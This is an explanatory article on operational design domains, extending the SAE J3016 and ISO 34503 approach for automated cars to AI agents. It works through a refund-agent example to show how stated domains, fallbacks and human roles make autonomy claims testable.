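# Operating domains for AI agents: stating where an agent works so that demonstrations do not overstate its autonomy

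## Agents, demonstrations and the driving standard for operating domains

An AI agent is an AI model placed in a software loop that lets it take actions, receive the results and continue towards a goal. The model is the trained part, a very large file of numbers. By itself, it only turns an input, usually text or images, into an output. The software around it, the harness, supplies the tools it can call, a memory of earlier steps, standing instructions, rules for retrying after an error and a rule for stopping. The agent's environment is the websites, files, databases, machines and people that its actions reach.

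Companies and researchers usually introduce an agent with a demonstration, a live or recorded run in which it completes a task. A demonstration shows that the agent and the setup around it worked once, but not which part was responsible for the result or whether they would work again later with different inputs.

Suppose a video shows an agent filling in expense claims for a small office. It reads forty receipts, enters them in the accounting system and submits the claim without a mistake. The success may be due to the model, which read a crumpled taxi receipt correctly. It may also be due to the harness, the software that adds up the entries, compares the sum with the card statement and makes the model try again until the two agree. A good deal may have come from preparation, which is anything people do before a run to make success more likely. The office manager scanned every receipt flat,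 took out the three in Japanese and rehearsed the same batch four times the day before. Some may have come from intervention, which is anything a person does during the run that changes its course. In this run, people typed in a login code and corrected a date when the agent mixed up the day and month.

Most successful runs draw on more than one of these. A buyer needs to know how much each contributed, because the purchase includes the model and the harness, but she has to supply the preparation and the intervention herself. She also needs to know which kinds of receipt, languages and accounting systems the agent can handle. The video shows one combination that worked, but not how much she can change it before the agent fails.

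### The driving task, the domain and the fallback

Makers of automated cars met this problem first. On film, a car circling a fenced test track looks much like one crossing Paris in November rain, because nobody is holding the wheel in either. The industry's common vocabulary for telling them apart is J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014 and wrote the present edition with ISO, the international federation of standards bodies. The main changes in that edition were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The edition is still current, but work on a successor began in August 2023, according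 to the project entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards institute.

The vocabulary starts from the task. What SAE International calls the dynamic driving task takes in everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, signalling. It leaves out the strategic part of driving, such as deciding where to go and when. A passenger who types in an address has therefore done none of the driving task. (With AI agents the same act deserves more suspicion, because a person who picks the task for a demonstration can pick one that the agent is likely to complete.)

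The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which the maker has specifically designed a system to function. It can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another example is a truck that carries parts from one seaport by a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in the daytime.

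Fallback is what happens when the system fails or leaves its ODD. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A driverless car with a failing computer might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help, or stop in its lane if nothing better is possible. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system that can drive in a freeway traffic jam may be unable to handle a crash scene there, except by alerting the person in the driver's seat.

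From these pieces SAE International builds its six levels, which record who does what while the system is switched on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stays ready to take over | Limited |
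| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. A claim of Level 4 alone means that nobody needs to stand by for the fallback, but it leaves out where, when and in what weather this holds. SAE International points out that people movers and airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, although its number is lower. The division of roles and the conditions of use are independent, but J3016 combines them in one scale for simplicity. An accurate description of anything from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore has to give both the level and the ODD, which J3016 together calls the "usage specification".

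People tend to drop the second half. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, drawing on a workshop with seven experts and a review of the literature, media and owners' manuals. SAE International insists that the levels are names and imply no ranking, but the paper reports that people still treat them as one. It also cites a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Seven experts are a small panel, and the survey measured beliefs about products, so it cannot show that J3016 caused the confusion. But it does suggest that little of the levels' technical meaning reaches consumers.

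Kim and colleagues also complain that J3016 does not discuss the environments and infrastructure in which automation operates. This seems half right. SAE International devotes a section to the ODD and makes it part of any accurate description. But it deliberately gives less detail on the attributes of an ODD than on the roles of person and system, so other bodies have had to list those attributes.

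### Remote help, and the word "autonomous"

A car with nobody inside may still be getting help from a person elsewhere. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, and the car continues to do all of the driving. For instance, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If a car meets unannounced road construction, the assistant can send it a new path around the works. In remote driving, the distant person performs some or all of the driving task, braking and steering in real time. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids that word because writers use it inconsistently. It states that remote driving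 "is not driving automation".

The distinction between remote advice and remote driving affects a system's level. If a system sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE International classes it as Level 3, even if the driver's seat is empty. Remote advice does not change the level, but it can include substantial help. At the construction site, the car did the steering, but a person solved the problem that had stopped it. Counting only remote driving would miss this help, which is one reason to measure the work of remote staff at robotaxi companies separately.

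In the office, a colleague intervenes whether they assist the agent by telling it that a smudged figure is 18.50 or do the remote driver's job by taking the mouse and filling in the form.

J3016 also lists terms that it does not use, starting with "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI had long applied the word to systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Over time people broadened it to cover the whole functioning of a system, until it meant no more than "automated". SAE International objects that this looser use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for something important, such as data. A vehicle that does should be considered "cooperative". Usage is also inconsistent. Some speakers reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above. The last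 objection is that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

The legal objection is the least useful of these, since hardly anyone who buys a car expects it to govern itself. The point about dependence applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A company can call its agent autonomous whether the agent ran with no help or had a person on call throughout.

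### How to write an ODD

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI) as PAS 1883, is the fullest public template. It sets out the attributes that an ODD for a Level 3 or Level 4 system has to cover. PAS 1883 then informed an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into guidance for applying that standard.

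The attributes fall into three groups. Scenery is whatever does not move: zones, road types, lane widths, surfaces, junctions, bridges and street furniture. It also includes temporary structures, such as the road works and construction detours Khastgir lists. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles such as fog and dust, light, and the radio and satellite connections that some vehicles depend on. Dynamic elements are other traffic, pedestrians, animals and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

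For each attribute, an ODD states what the system permits and what it excludes. It can do this with a checklist or with sentences of the form "we allow" and "we do not allow". Khastgir notes that a checklist is easier to fill in but handles dependencies badly. A vehicle might have a maximum speed of 70 miles per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain, and a yes-or-no checklist has no natural place for that condition. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a summary of ISO 34503, the international format allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and calls for objective boundaries.

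Objective boundaries are hard to write. PAS 1883 includes a real ODD, from a trial in a shared pedestrian space at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, written both as a checklist and in sentences. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only" but gives no number for "small", and the version in sentences permits them without any depth limit. The trial allowed rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour, but the ODD omits the measuring interval and area that Khastgir's own rules require. These matter because a shower can be far heavier for ten seconds in one street than its average over an hour across the town. If the specification's own worked example has these gaps, ordinary users will make similar mistakes.

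ASAM (2025), a standards association for simulation and testing in the car industry, addresses this problem with a file format called OpenODD, whose first full version came out in April 2025. An engineer writes the ODD in a structured language or a spreadsheet, using rules that include or exclude conditions, and software can convert one form into another without losing the rules. In a concept paper for the format, ASAM requires a description to be machine-readable and every attribute in it to be measurable and verifiable. A water depth, for example, would have to be given as "up to 2 centimetres" rather than "small". The format also describes the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. Because both descriptions use the same language, a program can compare them to check whether the vehicle is within its limits.

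At a 2026 ASAM seminar, Volkswagen engineer Andreas Richter told colleagues that the industry is not always clear about what it means by "ODD", "service area" and "scenarios", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary Level 4 shuttle that carries visitors between a hospital's car park and its main entrance.

| Group | Attribute | We allow | We do not allow |
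|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | The mapped 1.2 km loop in the hospital grounds | Any other road |
| Scenery | Surface | Asphalt, dry or wet; standing water up to 2 cm | Ice, snow cover, deeper water |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | None | Road works, detours, skips on the roadway |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 5 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the gauge on the hospital roof | Heavier rain |
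| Environment | Wind | Gusts up to 15 m/s | Stronger gusts |
| Environment | Light | Daylight above 2,000 lux | Dusk, night |
| Environment | Connection | Mobile data link and satellite positioning both working | Loss of either for more than two seconds |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, cars | Ambulances with lights flashing |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle speed | Up to 15 km/h | Higher speeds |

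One conditional rule goes with it: in rain above 2.5 mm/h, the maximum speed falls to 8 km/h.

In rain of 4 mm/h, this shuttle slows down but stays inside its domain. At 6 mm/h it is outside its domain and has to perform its fallback. All the conditions must hold at once, so a trench across the loop puts the shuttle outside its domain even in dry weather. Because the shuttle runs at a hospital, the exclusion of ambulances would make it stop many times a day. A prospective customer would want to know that before signing, but probably wouldn't learn it from a promotional film.

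The table also gives a viewer something to compare such a film with. Suppose the shuttle completes its loop at noon in June, in dry weather, with three pedestrians in view. The viewer can check the film against the written ODD and list what the demonstration did not test: rain, gusts, standing water, a lost data link, cyclists and the rule about speed.

The table deliberately omits the human driver or dispatcher, who is not part of the ODD in PAS 1883 but must take the ODD's limits into account. In J3016, the level of driving automation defines the human role. Software agents have no settled scale of levels, so an operating domain for an AI agent has to state the human roles along with the agent's permissions.

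### Leaving the domain

Domain exit is the moment when real conditions stop matching the stated domain. The boundary is seldom sharp. SAE International gives the example of a highway system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. The system can bridge the gap with a digital map or by following the car ahead, and the lapse need not count as an exit. If the lines stay hidden for longer, the system prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. The system itself determines when a lapse has become an exit, and its response depends on getting this right. According to SAE International, all Level 3 and Level 4 systems are designed to monitor and enforce their own limits.

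California's action against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, shows how important that monitoring is. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, in which a Waymo car moved to pass highway patrol officers who were trying to hold back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

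The California DMV's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo, which had offered freeway driving in five of its operating areas, then paused it everywhere else too, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, as Potter pointed out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

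Whether the cars on Route 101 left their domain depends on how Waymo had defined it. J3016 gives an example of each case. In one, a freeway system's ODD requires a road "not under construction", so a car that drives into a closure has left its ODD without detecting it and has performed no fallback. In the other, a driverless car asks a remote assistant for a path around unannounced works "within its ODD", so a car that drives into a closure has failed at the driving task. Film of the event looks the same in both cases, but fixing the first means making the car recognise its limits, while fixing the second means making it drive better within them.

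The DMV excluded freeways from the domain altogether, although the trouble lay in construction zones. Excluding only construction zones would probably have achieved little, because a limit protects people only if the system can detect that it has reached it, and a car that drives into a closure has presumably failed to recognise the closure or its meaning. Freeways are fixed and appear on the map, whereas a line of cones may have been put out an hour ago. The imaginary hospital shuttle has the same weakness in its third row, which names "road works", a condition the shuttle may have difficulty detecting.

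### Who checks a declared domain

According to SAE International, the manufacturer of a feature determines its requirements, ODD and level of automation, and defines its proper use. The levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured" because no complete set of tests exists that could verify them conclusively. They express what the manufacturer intends, so a system designed as Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 merely because it comes to a road it cannot drive on. J3016 imposes no requirements, so nobody can fail to comply with it.

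This is reasonable for a vocabulary, whose purpose is to let engineers and lawyers talk about the same thing, but it makes the declared level weak evidence of how a system performs. The level records what the maker intended, so a single failure does not refute it and a single successful demonstration does not confirm it.

The ODD standards only partly close the gap. Khastgir requires the system to monitor the attributes of its ODD while it drives, and requires developers to demonstrate test procedures for those attributes. But PAS 1883 does not cover the basic test procedures or the detailed requirements for monitoring, and neither does ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). A maker can therefore write an ODD in the correct form and still have tested the system only in easy conditions well within its limits. SAE International notes that a narrow ODD may reflect revenue prospects or risk management, so it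 does not necessarily show what the technology cannot do. A maker may also redraw the domain after a failure to exclude that failure, unless someone kept a dated copy of the earlier version.

Governments can add their own checks, as California did through its permits after the cars were already on the road. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026.

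With a machine-readable ODD, an investigator could at least compare the conditions recorded at the time of an incident with the declared limits and find out within minutes whether the vehicle was inside its domain. She would need the full declaration as it stood that day and the vehicle's record of its surroundings, and the maker usually holds both.

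## First view: every autonomy claim needs a written operating domain

The idea of writing ODDs for AI systems other than cars predates most AI agents. Khlaaf (2023) proposed it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper that the security company Trail of Bits published on 7 March 2023. The paper appeared on a preprint server only in June 2026, so readers could easily mistake it for a recent paper.

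Khlaaf complained that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore where people will use it. A general model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that nobody can assess them all. Aviation avoids this problem because regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise assess a general model's risks separately for each intended use.

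The argument is stronger still for claims about autonomy, because nobody can disprove a claim that has no stated conditions. Suppose a company announces that its agent "handles refunds autonomously", and a customer complains that it turned down a valid request in Portuguese. The company replies that it only meant requests in English. Another customer receives her refund twice, and the company replies that the courier's tracking system, which the agent needs, was down that day. Both replies may be honest, but the company can find one for any failure, so no failure can disprove the announcement. Successes don't support it either, because a 95 per cent success rate is informative only if the company states which requests it covers.

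Writing the conditions down beforehand settles which failures count against the claim. A tester then knows where to draw her sample, and a buyer can check whether her own shop resembles the one described. These benefits don't depend on how good the agent is, and a mediocre agent with an accurately stated domain is more useful to a buyer than an excellent one whose limits she has to discover herself.

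Khlaaf's template has five categories: the application, such as health, law or finance; the people involved, from end users to the workers who label training data; the "vector", meaning the part of the system where a problem enters; the protected characteristics of the people affected, such as race or disability; and the assets at stake. An assessor goes through combinations of these categories and writes down the hazards. One sample entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents part of the population. When someone uses it on non-white skin, it is more likely to miss a cancer.

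This is a good way to find hazards, but it is hardly an ODD in the carmakers' sense. Several of Khlaaf's categories describe who or what could be harmed, and an assessor can fill in every field without stating any limits. The template also has no place for the actions a system may take. This omission mattered less in early 2023, when most models only produced text or images. The entry for humans in the loop has aged best. Khlaaf lists nine roles for them, including "warm body", and argues that a vague account of the human's role hides risk.

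### Operating domains for agents

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so its operating domain needs a list of permitted actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five elements and illustrates it with an agent that does compliance work at a financial firm.

| Element | Meaning | The compliance agent |
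|---|---|---|
| Permissions (Π) | Actions the agent may take | Flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report, escalate; no loan approvals or trades |
| Domain scope (Σ) | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Rules that must hold in every run | Never tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report on them |
| Governance constraints (Γ) | Regulations that bound its decisions | US rules against money laundering |
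| Autonomy level (Λ) | How far it may act alone, from L0 to L3 | L2: acts within its bounds and escalates when uncertain |

A run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is on the list of permissions, the subject falls within the domain scope, and all the safety properties and governance constraints hold. This test does not include the autonomy level, so an L2 agent that should have asked a person but carried on without asking would still pass, unless another element of the envelope also required it to ask.

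Tuan and Sanyal attach the envelope to a trust certificate, a signed file that also holds the test scenarios, results, verdict and date. The signature ties the certificate to one combination of code, model version and "ontology", a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules. Changing any of these voids the certificate, which also expires after a set time. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is Approved. One that passes between 80 and 95 per cent is Conditional, and a senior person has to review it before release. One that passes less than 80 per cent is Rejected, and the platform blocks it.

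Binding the certificate to a version is the most useful part, since a demonstration of one model in March is weak evidence about the model that replaces it in June. The verdict is less convincing because a safety property must hold in every run. An agent can fail five scenarios in a hundred and still get Approved, even if one of those failures was telling a customer about a secret report.

Tuan and Sanyal tested only their scenario generation. They had a language model write 1,800 scenarios by four methods and measured how many of 125 regulatory requirements each method covered. Scenarios built from the ontology covered 48.3 per cent, against 33.1 per cent for a method that invents user personas. The ontology's lead over prompting the model without extra material was too small to be statistically reliable, and it gave no advantage in finding 25 planted faults. The framework requires 95 per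 cent coverage for a certificate, about twice what the best method achieved. No agent in the pilot met the threshold for approval, and the certificate and the gate that would enforce it remain designs. The paper discloses that Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and that one person designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, offer a claim with four blanks to fill in: this agent works reliably with so much autonomy, in this context, for these kinds of action, behind these controls. In symbols the scope of the claim is

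S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment, T the autonomy tier, O the ODD, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls. The ODD here is only the context: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The permissions and human roles that an agent's full operating domain also has to state belong to the other axes.

Each blank can be wrong in a different way. The autonomy claim fails if the approval logs show people clicking "yes" by reflex. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain, and the action claim fails if its login allows actions outside A⁺. The controls claim fails if a control appears in the documents but not in the running system. Of the 2026 proposals, this one most directly addresses the worry about claims that can't be refuted.

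One worked example is a coding agent for internal software. It may read code, run tests and open a pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review). It may not merge or deploy the change, or read secrets such as passwords. The claim lasts one month, or until someone makes a material change to the model, the tools or the controls. The profile also sets "floors", conditions the agent must meet however good its average is. An agent that attempts one catastrophic action gets no profile, so a high pass rate cannot hide the failure as it can under the trust certificate.

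The profile also shows how good the evidence is. At Level 1 the institution has only compiled its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it has tested the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor has run the tests. The headline level is the lowest across the four axes, so a thoroughly tested list of permissions cannot make up for an untested domain. This is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments.

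Like a self-driving car, an agent has to detect when it leaves its domain. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build that check into their definition. They define the ODD as the subset of reachable world states in which somebody has certified the agent to act. The ODD has five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, governance (who has authorised what) and social norms such as privacy. While running, the system estimates the current state and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether that state lies in the ODD. If it doesn't, all later guarantees lapse, and the system restricts the plan, hands over to a person or brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

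The running example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. Room 15 is off limits because of a clinical procedure, so the system drops that visit from the plan. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the ODD if the robot keeps to a speed limit. A separate "autonomy envelope" sets how freely the robot may act in the current conditions, which tools it may use and how long it may go before the next check. The robot can therefore lose some freedom without leaving the ODD.

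The ODD check is the middle layer of three. The first compares the plan with the user's intent and the rules, and the last controls the robot's movements. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, regardless of how their failures depend on one another. Three layers at 99 per cent each therefore guarantee only 97 per cent for the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues admit that standard statistics cannot yet supply these probabilities for language-model agents, because each step of a run depends on the steps before it. They have not tested their approach, and the numbers in their example are illustrative. The ODD check also depends on the agent's estimate of the world, so an agent that misreads its surroundings will also misjudge whether it is inside its domain.

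*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) separates what an agent can do from what an organisation has authorised it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and applies it to a data-engineering agent in real use, whose owners deliberately kept it below the level it was capable of. The "Agent Operating Envelope" in *AI-GRACE* lists permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, and the agent's accounts, data, tools and counterparties. It also sets limits on resources and duration, and conditions for calling in a person or withdrawing permission.

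In AI-GRACE's fictional example, a bank wants an assistant that explains bills and pays them. The bank's payment service already works, but nobody has shown that the assistant can use it safely. Cuneo and colleagues record the connection between the assistant and the service as "not yet demonstrated", and the bank authorises engineering work but not a launch. Cuneo and colleagues state that nobody has validated the method empirically.

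Launch claims tend to blur the distinction between what an agent is allowed to do and what it can do well. An €80 limit on refunds, like a narrow operational design domain (ODD) for a self-driving car, may reflect caution rather than inability, and permission to do a task is not evidence of skill at it.

| Proposal | What the domain states | Response to leaving it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
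| Khlaaf | Application, people, vector, protected characteristics, assets | None set | Position paper |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Permissions, subjects, safety properties, regulations, autonomy level | Pause, undo or escalate | Experiment on generating test scenarios only |
| Hsu and colleagues | Autonomy tier, context, permitted and prohibited actions, controls | Halt, refuse or escalate; the claim no longer holds | Working draft with invented examples |
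| Bensalem and colleagues | Certified states of the world in five dimensions | Restrict the plan, hand over or reach a minimal risk condition | Position paper |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Actions, approvals, accounts, data, tools, counterparties, limits, duration | Escalate or withdraw permission | Fictional example |

None of the five includes much about limits on a software agent's inputs, such as language, length or image quality. These limits are the closest equivalent to a self-driving car's limits on rain and fog.

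### The operating domain of a refund agent

Here is a full operating domain for an imaginary agent at an online kitchenware shop in Cork. It needs a rule for anything it doesn't list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two such rules from the OpenODD format for cars. In restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the domain, and in permissive mode, it is inside. The shop uses restrictive mode, so the right-hand column lists only the exclusions that somebody might otherwise doubt. This is version 1.3, valid from 1 to 31 December 2026.

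| Part | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refund requests because the customer sent the item back, it arrived broken or it never arrived | Exchanges, warranty claims, disputes through a bank, any mention of an injury |
| Orders | Placed in the last 60 days, for delivery in Ireland, with one card payment in euros | Gift cards, business accounts, goods from other sellers on the site |
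| Software | One exact model version; harness 4.2; payment interface 7; refund policy of 2 November 2026 | Any other version of any of these |
| Inputs | Messages in English, up to 500 words in all; up to four photographs of at least one megapixel; a courier record less than an hour old | Other languages, video, links, attached documents |
| Permissions | Read the order, the courier record and the customer's past refunds; write to that customer; refund the original card, up to €80 per order alone and up to €200 with a clerk's approval | Any other card or account, vouchers, changes to orders or addresses, web browsing, running code |
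| Human roles | Weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00: a refund clerk answers within 30 minutes, and a supervisor can stop all payments within 5 | Nights, weekends, holidays, and any time when either post is empty |
| Budget | Per request: 25 tool calls and €0.40 of computing. Per day: 120 requests and €4,000 in refunds | Anything above these limits |

A clerk's approval covers one order, one card and one amount, and lapses if any of them changes. A second table covers domain exit.

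| Sign of domain exit | What detects it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A software version differs from the list | The harness, before each request | The agent stops until the supervisor restarts it |
| The courier record is more than an hour old | The harness | The request waits, and goes to the clerk after two hours |
| The amount, card or daily total breaks a limit | The payment service | The service refuses the payment, and the request goes to the clerk |
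| The clerk has not answered for 30 minutes | A timer in the harness | The agent takes no new requests, and the supervisor gets an alert |
| Breakage claims for one product reach five times their monthly average | An hourly count in the order database | All requests about that product go to the clerk |
| The message mentions an injury or falls outside the three grounds | The model, when it reads the message | The request goes to the clerk |

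When a request goes to the clerk, the agent tells the customer that a person will reply within one working day and hands over a record of what it has done. If the payment service stops responding halfway through a refund, the agent must not retry, because the first attempt may have gone through. The clerk checks the payment record instead, much as Cuneo and colleagues require for their bank.

Suppose a customer in Galway writes that her €64 casserole dish arrived cracked and attaches two clear photographs. Her request is inside the domain, so the agent may pay her. If she adds that she cut her hand on the dish, the request is outside the domain, even though the dish and the price are the same. If her card has expired and she wants the money sent to a new card, the agent may not pay her, even if she is being honest.

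The row on human roles sets requirements for the shop as well as the agent. If the clerk takes two hours to answer, the stated conditions no longer hold, and a good result from that afternoon does not support the claim.

### Rewriting a launch claim

Suppose the shop had planned to announce, "Our AI agent handles refunds end to end, fully autonomously, around the clock." "Around the clock" is inconsistent with the domain, and "fully autonomously" is inconsistent with the clerk's involvement. To replace the sentence, the shop needs test results as well as the domain.

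In October the shop received 2,000 refund requests, of which 1,240 met the conditions on task, orders and inputs. In November it ran the agent on 400 of these, which it drew at random, and two experienced clerks decided what the right outcome was. It also tried 100 requests from outside the domain to see whether the agent would stop. With these (invented) results the announcement could read:

> This is operating domain 1.3 for our refund agent, valid until 31 December 2026 or the next software change. On weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00, with a clerk and a supervisor on duty, the agent settles refund requests in English for card orders delivered in Ireland. It pays up to €80 without approval. In October, 62 per cent of our requests were of the kinds it accepts. In a test on 400 of them, it settled 352 correctly by itself, passed 36 to a clerk and got 12 wrong. Given 100 requests from outside its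 domain, it handed 94 to staff and wrongly acted on 6. The full domain is on our website.

The claim can now be shown to be wrong. One €95 refund made without approval would refute the part about permissions, and 40 errors in the next 400 requests would cast serious doubt on the error rate. A buyer can also estimate how much work the agent would save. It correctly settled 88 per cent of the requests inside its domain by itself, and these were 62 per cent of the total, so it would spare the clerks about 55 per cent of the shop's refunds, which is useful but far from "end to end".

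The new version won't appeal to marketing departments. A headline could use a short form, such as "settles about half of our refund requests without a clerk, on weekdays", as long as it links to the full version.

### Conditions that nobody can list

The obvious objection is that a customer can write anything, so no table can cover every case. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, concede that completely describing an open environment could be intractable. An analyst who attempted this for a robot would have to record the height, clothing and headgear of everyone it might meet, and much of this would have no bearing on safety. The problem is harder for internal platforms on which staff build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues note that the American bank BNY reports 20,000 employees building agents on such a platform, and they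 accept that a single profile for a whole platform would be too broad to constrain any agent.

Restrictive mode partly solves this, because the shop lists what may happen and everything else is outside the domain. It works well for actions because a harness gives an agent a finite set of tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes an airline's customer-support agent that can look up or refund tickets but cannot reach the internet or run code, so nobody has to foresee what harm it might do on the web. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle in proposing a ceiling for platforms, with software that makes certain actions unavailable to every agent.

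This works much less well for inputs. "English, up to 500 words" is a short table entry, but it allows more messages than anyone could read, and one of them may contain instructions to the agent disguised as a complaint.

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that a written domain may not capture where a trained model works well. People describe a domain in categories that matter to them, such as fog, rain or road layout. The model works on arrays of numbers, and the cases it handles badly may not fit any category a person would think of. One of their examples is a piece of street art that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. Another is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of what was in front of it before killing a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Ryan and McDermid expect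 a tighter human-written domain to close a few gaps at best, and at worst to give false confidence.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop starts selling bowls with a crackle glaze, whose fine lines are decoration. Customers send photographs, and the agent mistakes the lines for damage and refunds them. The order, the photographs and the amount are inside the domain, and neither table has a row for glaze.

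Something similar happened in a trial at a Vietnamese bank that Tuan and Sanyal describe. Their agent screened new customers alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese ones. Sanctions screening was part of the agent's task, but its competence depended on whether names had accent marks. A misconfigured rule caused the fault, so this kind of mismatch is not limited to trained models. Simulated tests exposed it, which supports testing inside a domain more than trusting the list that defines it.

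A monitor for domain exit that uses the same human categories as the written domain has the same blind spots. The refund agent's first five signs of exit are dependable because they need no judgement from the model, but none of them detects a misread photograph. The count of breakage claims comes closest, although a new bowl has no monthly average to compare it with. Checking results would catch more. A clerk who re-examined twenty randomly chosen settled requests a day would probably find the glaze problem before long, even if nobody had predicted it.

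Ryan and McDermid would go further by examining the model to find the domain in which it actually works, then monitoring for that domain. They still start design from the human-written domain, so their proposal corrects the first view more than it rejects it. They say they are unsure how feasible it is.

Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with a coarse description of the domain and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows the need for it. For a delivery robot, they would begin with "moisture" and refine it only after learning whether the danger is a wet floor or a wet lens. They also define a reduced domain, in which a system may continue with restrictions after a fault or a change in its surroundings. The refund agent could still process returns if its photograph viewer failed. After the first mistaken payment for a crackle-glazed bowl, the shop would revise the domain to exclude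 such bowls in version 1.4.

A company, like a carmaker, can also revise the domain to exclude tasks its agent has failed. To prevent this, the company should count each failure against the version of the domain in force at the time, and publish the share of real work that falls inside the domain. If the refund agent's error rate fell from 3 to 1 per cent while that share fell from 62 to 30 per cent, the agent might not have improved.

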